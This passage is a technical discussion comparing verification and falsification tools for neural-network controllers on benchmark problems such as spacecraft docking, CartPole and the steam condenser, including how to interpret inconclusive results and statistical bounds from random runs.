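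| Single pendulum* | 2 × 25 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Airplane* | 100, 100 and 20 | 14.6 | no | 61.1 | no | – | – |
| Attitude control | 3 × 64 | 3.5 | no | 20.0 | 2.4 | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | no | no | no | no | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | no | no | no | no | – | – |
| Navigation, standard | 2 × 64 | 865 | 265 | no | no | – | – |
| Navigation, trained on sets | 2 × 64 | 106 | 7.4 | no | no | – | – |

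The four problems with an asterisk have specifications that fail in discrete time, so their times are for computing reachable sets, not for completing proofs. In continuous time, only the airplane's specification fails, and several tools prove the other three. The pendulum's failure in discrete time fits the earlier estimate that Euler steps could push it past its limit.

Akinwande and colleagues count CLIPPER as solving ten of the 12 problems and CORA as solving eight. If only proofs count, CLIPPER leads six to five. It proves attitude control, which CORA doesn't, and is faster on cruise control and TORA. CORA is faster on the unicycle and both navigation controllers, and it is 14 times faster on the navigation controller trained on sets. Akinwande and colleagues suggest this is because CLIPPER encloses states in boxes, which fit poorly when the set of states rotates.

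They attribute CORA's failures on the airplane and attitude control to the number of state variables and the size of the networks. The competition results make this doubtful, because CORA verifies attitude control in 5 s and the 12-state quadrotor in 33 s in continuous time. The failures may instead be due to the discrete-time versions or the settings.

The comparison is also limited because CLIPPER's developers ran all the tools themselves and had to change CROWN-Reach's source code to make it work in discrete time. CROWN-Reach then failed on cruise control, which it verifies in under three seconds in the competition. The developers did check the settings against each tool's own competition scripts, and they gave CORA separate settings for each benchmark after finding it had been running with general defaults.

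The effect of network size is clearest for OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which encode the loop as mixed-integer programs. OvertPoly's times rise from 1.1 s for 50 neurons to 12 s for 100, 562 s for 300 and 3,941 s for 500. The plants and horizons also differ, so network size may not explain the whole increase. CLIPPER's times don't show the same pattern. It took 0.7 s on TORA, whose controller has 300 neurons, and 865 s on the standard navigation controller, which has 128.

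CLIPPER never split on a neuron in any of these problems. In its initial pass over the unicycle, only seven of the 500 neurons had an input that could be positive or negative, and the rest needed no approximation. Akinwande and colleagues attribute most of the error to the plant. On benchmarks of this size, a larger network can therefore add very little error.

Splitting at later steps helped moderately. In a test with 96 subproblems each, it made the unicycle's final sets 1.4 times smaller by volume than splitting only the initial set did, but took 25% longer. For attitude control, it made the final sets 1.7 times smaller and took 15% longer.

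Akinwande and colleagues also tried a much larger network, in an emergency braking system that works from images. The plant has only two state variables, distance and speed. Earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided, because the combined network became too large to analyse over more than three control steps at a time. Using CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these cells. A simple calculation seems to account for 1,105 of those, since a car that would stop in time from drag alone is safe whatever the network does. They expect the remaining 2,752 cells to need splits on individual neurons.

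## What an inconclusive result means

A reachability tool returns one of three verdicts, and a falsifier either finds a violation or doesn't. Running both on one problem therefore gives six combinations:

| Reachability tool | Falsifier | What follows | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| verified | no violation | the specification holds for the whole initial set | check that the model matches the real system |
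| verified | counterexample | the problems differ, or one result is wrong | compare the problems, then validate the run |
| falsified | counterexample | the specification fails | repair the controller or shrink the initial set |
| falsified | no violation | the specification fails, and the search missed it | use the known violation to improve the search |
| unknown | counterexample | the specification fails, if the run survives a validated simulation | validate the run |
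| unknown | no violation | nothing certain | tighten the enclosure and search where it fails |

Different problems can explain the second row, as with the single pendulum under continuous feedback, even though it looks the most alarming. The last row is the hardest to interpret because the controller may be safe and the enclosure too loose, or the controller may fail from a few starting states that the search never tried.

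### Spacecraft docking

The docking benchmark is in the last row. A network steers a small spacecraft towards another one by setting its thrust along two axes once per second. With x and y for the position relative to the target in metres, and u₁ and u₂ for the thrust, the equations are

x'' = 3n²x + 2ny' + u₁/12
y'' = −2nx' + u₂/12

where 12 is the mass in kilograms and n = 0.001027 describes the orbit. For 40 s, the speed has to obey

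√(x'² + y'²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²)

The limit is 0.2 m/s at the target and rises by about 0.002 m/s for each metre away from it. Both coordinates start between 70 and 106, and both velocities between −0.28 and 0.28.

These numbers leave almost no margin at one corner of the initial set. At x = y = 70, the distance is 99 m and the speed limit is 0.403 m/s. A spacecraft whose velocity components both have magnitude 0.28 m/s moves at 0.396 m/s, which is 0.007 m/s below the limit. If it headed straight for the target with its thrusters off, it would break the limit after about 11 s, because the limit falls as it approaches. The controller therefore has to brake. A mistaken thrust of 0.09 N in the direction of motion would use up the margin in one control period.

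A braking controller pushes against the spacecraft's direction of motion. If a tool loses part of the link between velocity and thrust, its enclosure includes runs in which the network pushes a fast spacecraft even faster. Sasaki and colleagues report that JuliaReach proves the specification when the initial velocities are limited to between −0.14 and 0.14. This limit raises the smallest initial margin from 0.007 to 0.205, leaving 28 times as much room for such errors.

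The docking speed limit is harder to check than most AINNCS specifications, which compare a set with a box or a linear inequality, because it is a curved condition on all four state variables. A simple check compares the highest speed in the enclosure with the limit at the shortest distance. Suppose at some moment the nearest spacecraft is 95 m away and moves at 0.36 m/s, while another is 145 m away and moves at 0.42 m/s. Their limits are 0.395 m/s and 0.498 m/s, so both are safe. The simple check compares 0.42 m/s with 0.395 m/s and fails. Splitting the range of positions would reduce this error, but neither CORA's nor JuliaReach's developers report doing so here.

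Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear specification for the benchmark remaining unsolved, but that can't fully explain CORA's result. CORA's developers say that the reachable set "explodes over time" although the simulations look stable, and an enclosure that grows like this would fail a simpler speed limit too. A more likely cause is that CORA loses too much of the dependence between state and thrust over 40 control periods. The plant is a less likely cause, since its equations are linear and have an exact solution while the thrust is constant.

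Two papers from 2026 reuse parts of the docking problem, but neither seems to settle it:

- *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) applies the AINNCS speed limit at all times, including between samples, but trains its own controller with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. A proof for that network wouldn't carry over.
- *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps the equations of motion but combines a conventional linear controller with a correction from a new network. It bounds how strongly a disturbance in the thrust can affect the motion, which is a different property.

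A falsifier for this benchmark should concentrate on the corner at x = y = 70 with velocities towards the target. Every run from that corner at full speed has a robustness of at most 0.007, even if the controller brakes perfectly, so a small positive value there does not indicate a fault.

### One tool's unknown and another's proof

CORA returns "unknown" for the double pendulum with the "less robust" controller, which CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both prove safe. Those two tools split the initial set, while CORA's developers mention no splitting for this problem, so CORA might well find a proof with smaller boxes. JuliaReach returns "unknown" for the quadrotor, though CORA and CROWN-Reach both find a proof. The verdict therefore depends on the tool and its settings as well as on the controller.

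The 2026 results tables contain five "unknown" entries on four problems. Other tools have proved two of these, the double pendulum and the quadrotor. The other two, docking and CartPole, are still open for their full initial sets, and no tool has found a violation in any of the four. An "unknown" in this competition is therefore weak evidence against a controller. Part of the reason is that CORA usually simulates random runs before it attempts a proof, so controllers with common violations tend to be marked "falsified".

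An engineer can learn more from an "unknown" by looking at where the proof failed. If a tool splits the initial set repeatedly and the unresolved boxes are scattered and shrinking in total volume, more splitting will probably finish the proof. If the boxes keep clustering around one point, the margin there is probably very thin or negative, and that point is the best place to start simulating. Where the true margin is exactly zero, splitting may never finish, because any error in the enclosure makes it cross the limit.

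### How the tables count partial proofs

Some proofs cover only part of the initial set, and the teams mark them differently:

| Tool and problem | Reduction | Share of the volume | Mark in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, CartPole | all four ranges cut to 40% | 2.6% | verified, with an asterisk |
| JuliaReach, docking | both velocity ranges halved | 25% | unknown |
| JuliaReach, quadrotor | six ranges cut to a hundredth | one trillionth | unknown |

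JuliaReach's docking proof covers a much larger share of its initial set than CORA's CartPole proof, yet only CORA's is marked as verified in its results table. Counting check marks would therefore credit CORA for a kind of result that appears only in the text for JuliaReach. JuliaReach's convention is safer, because a check mark then means that the problem was verified as stated. CORA's is also defensible, because an asterisk flags the result and the text specifies how the initial set was reduced.

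Other restrictions have no asterisk. The VerticalCAS proofs assume that the pilot follows a fixed rule, but only the instance name indicates this assumption. JuliaReach's unicycle proof assumes a constant disturbance. Writing "verified for" followed by the exact set and assumptions would be clearer.

A partial proof can still be useful. If a supervisor program allows docking to begin only when both velocities are between −0.14 and 0.14, JuliaReach's proof covers every permitted start.

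The proof can also help with faster starts. The network reads the state but not the time, so a run that enters the smaller set at a sampling instant is safe for the next 40 s. A tool would only need to show that runs with faster starts slow down enough without breaking the limit first, which might take a few control periods instead of 40. Runs that start near the edge of the position range could drift out of it while braking, so they would need a proof for a slightly larger range. Sasaki and colleagues don't report trying this.

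### What random runs without a violation are worth

JuliaReach's developers also say that simulations indicate the docking controller is correct. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, which they don't give.

Suppose that a share p of the initial set leads to a violation. If someone draws n starting states independently and uniformly from the set, the probability that all of them miss the failing part is (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

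(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. For 1,500 runs, the budget in the falsification category, the bound is 0.2%. If more than 0.2% of the starts failed, 1,500 random runs would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a violation. This does not mean that the controller has a 95% probability of being safe. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n, or 0.3% for 1,500 runs.

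A share of 0.2% sounds tiny, but in several dimensions it can be a large region. The table shows how far a block with 0.2% of the volume extends along each side of the search space:

| Problem | Numbers to choose | Extent along each side |
|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.5% |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 21% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 35% |
| Steam condenser, 20 segments | 20 | 73% |

For docking, 1,500 runs without a violation would not rule out a failing block that extends 7.6 m along each position axis and 0.12 m/s along each velocity axis. Ten times as many runs would reduce its volume by a factor of ten, but each side by a factor of only 1.8.

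The bound also depends on how the engineer samples the starting states. With uniform sampling, it limits the share of the box that leads to failure. That share can differ from the probability of failure in use, because a real spacecraft may start near one corner far more often than a uniform sample does. For input signals, the bound covers only those that the chosen format can produce.

Partial proofs make random runs more informative. JuliaReach has proved the docking specification for a quarter of the initial set, so an engineer can draw all 1,500 starts from the remaining three quarters. If none fails, the bound on the failing share is 0.2% of that part, or 0.15% of the whole set. If splitting left only 1% of the set unresolved, the same 1,500 runs with no failures would lower the bound to 0.002% of the whole set.

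### Why the bound excludes guided searches

The derivation assumes that each run is a fresh draw from the whole set. A guided falsifier uses earlier results to choose the next run, so most of its runs may come from one small region.

For example, suppose a falsifier starts with 50 random runs, then follows falling robustness into a region where the margin is small but always positive, and spends its other 1,450 runs there. Suppose also that 2% of the set fails, all of it outside that region. The 50 random runs have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of missing the failing part, and the later runs all miss it. Applying 3/n to all 1,500 runs would give a bound of 0.2%, a tenth of the true share. Only the 50 random runs can be used for the bound, which is then 6%.

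Guided search is still the better way to find rare violations. For one requirement on the line of cars, random search found no violation in its ten trials, while CRLFal found one in most of its trials with the same input format. The 15,000 random runs bound the share of runs that fail at 0.02%, which is consistent with CRLFal's result because the share can be below 0.02% without being zero. An engineer can use a fixed number of random runs to get a bound and the rest of the budget for a guided search.

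### Part-X's bounds

Part-X is meant to give a guarantee even though it guides its search. It fits Gaussian processes to the robustness values in each region and uses them to estimate lower and upper 95% bounds on the share of the search space that violates the requirement. Khandait and colleagues list a limit of 2,000 simulations, followed by 20 rounds of 500 evaluations. Those 10,000 evaluations exceed the simulation limit, so they presumably use the fitted models rather than the real system.

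If the bounds rely on models of the robustness, they are only as accurate as those models. Suppose the model of a region predicts a robustness of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A violation would be six standard deviations away, so the estimated failing share would be practically zero. But if the real robustness has a narrow dip between two samples, the model won't show it. The 3/n bound doesn't have this weakness because it needs no model of the system.

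Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse the bounds in depth, but their tables allow a test. In 2025, Part-X gave an upper bound of exactly zero for all of the following problems:

| Requirement | Input format | Part-X's successes | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: stay in second gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | fixed | 10 of 10 | random search: 10 of 10 |
| Line of cars: keep every gap above 7.5 | fixed | 10 of 10 | random search: 6 of 10 |
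| Line of cars: gap between the last two | fixed | 0 of 10 | FReaK: 10 of 10; ForeSee: 7 of 10 |
| F-16: stay above the ground | no input signal | 0 | ConBO-LS: 10 of 10 |
| Steam condenser: keep the pressure in range | free | 0 | FReaK: 10 of 10 |

The first two rows are inconsistent, since Part-X found violations in every trial but estimated the share of violating signals at zero. Random search needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation of the transmission requirement, which suggests that about 1.3% of signals violate it. For the requirement on the gaps between all the cars, random search's successes and failures together suggest a share of about 0.07%.

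The F-16 result is also hard to explain away. The search varies only three initial angles, so there is no signal format to choose, and ConBO-LS belongs to the same toolbox as Part-X. (The organisers' software doesn't support the F-16 model, so nobody has checked those violations independently.)

The bounds can also be too high. For the levitating magnet with free signals, Part-X estimated that between 48% and 88% of the search space fails. Random sampling would then find a violation after about two simulations on average, but Part-X needed 15. The cause might be the method, the settings or a mistake in the table. These figures shouldn't count as guarantees until the discrepancies are explained.

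### The steam condenser

The condenser is the row where different input formats could explain the conflict. FReaK's ten confirmed violations show that some signals break the requirement, but Part-X's bound applies only to the signals Part-X could generate.

With free signals, Part-X draws a smooth curve through evenly spaced control points. FReaK's developers also use evenly spaced points, but connect them with a smooth curve or constant segments, depending on the model. Khandait and colleagues don't say which of these FReaK used for the condenser, or how many control points either tool had.

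The number of points could be decisive, because the requirement covers only the last 5 of 35 s. Ten evenly spaced points are about 3.9 s apart, which gives the input little chance to swing up and down within that window, whereas 36 points are 1 s apart and allow several swings. ATheNA's developers apparently expected such swings to matter, since their hand-written score for the condenser rewards a large difference between the highest and lowest input from 29.5 s onwards. But ATheNA found no violation either, so large swings may not be enough.

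If Part-X's format can't produce any violating signal, its upper bound of zero is correct for its search space, and FReaK's violations lie outside that space. With 20 constant segments, no tool found a violation and Part-X gave an upper bound of 0.0027%. These results fit the explanation, but FReaK has no result in that format.

The other explanation is that Part-X's models missed violations within its own search space. The transmission and F-16 results make this plausible. There are no random search results to help distinguish between the two explanations, because the organisers didn't run random search on the condenser with free signals.

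An engineer could check Part-X's bound by fitting each of FReaK's ten confirmed inputs as closely as possible with Part-X's control points and simulating the results. If a fitted signal still breaks the requirement, Part-X's search space contains violations and its bound is wrong. If none does, the disagreement more likely comes from the tools' different input formats, and running Part-X again with FReaK's format would show whether it can find the violations there.
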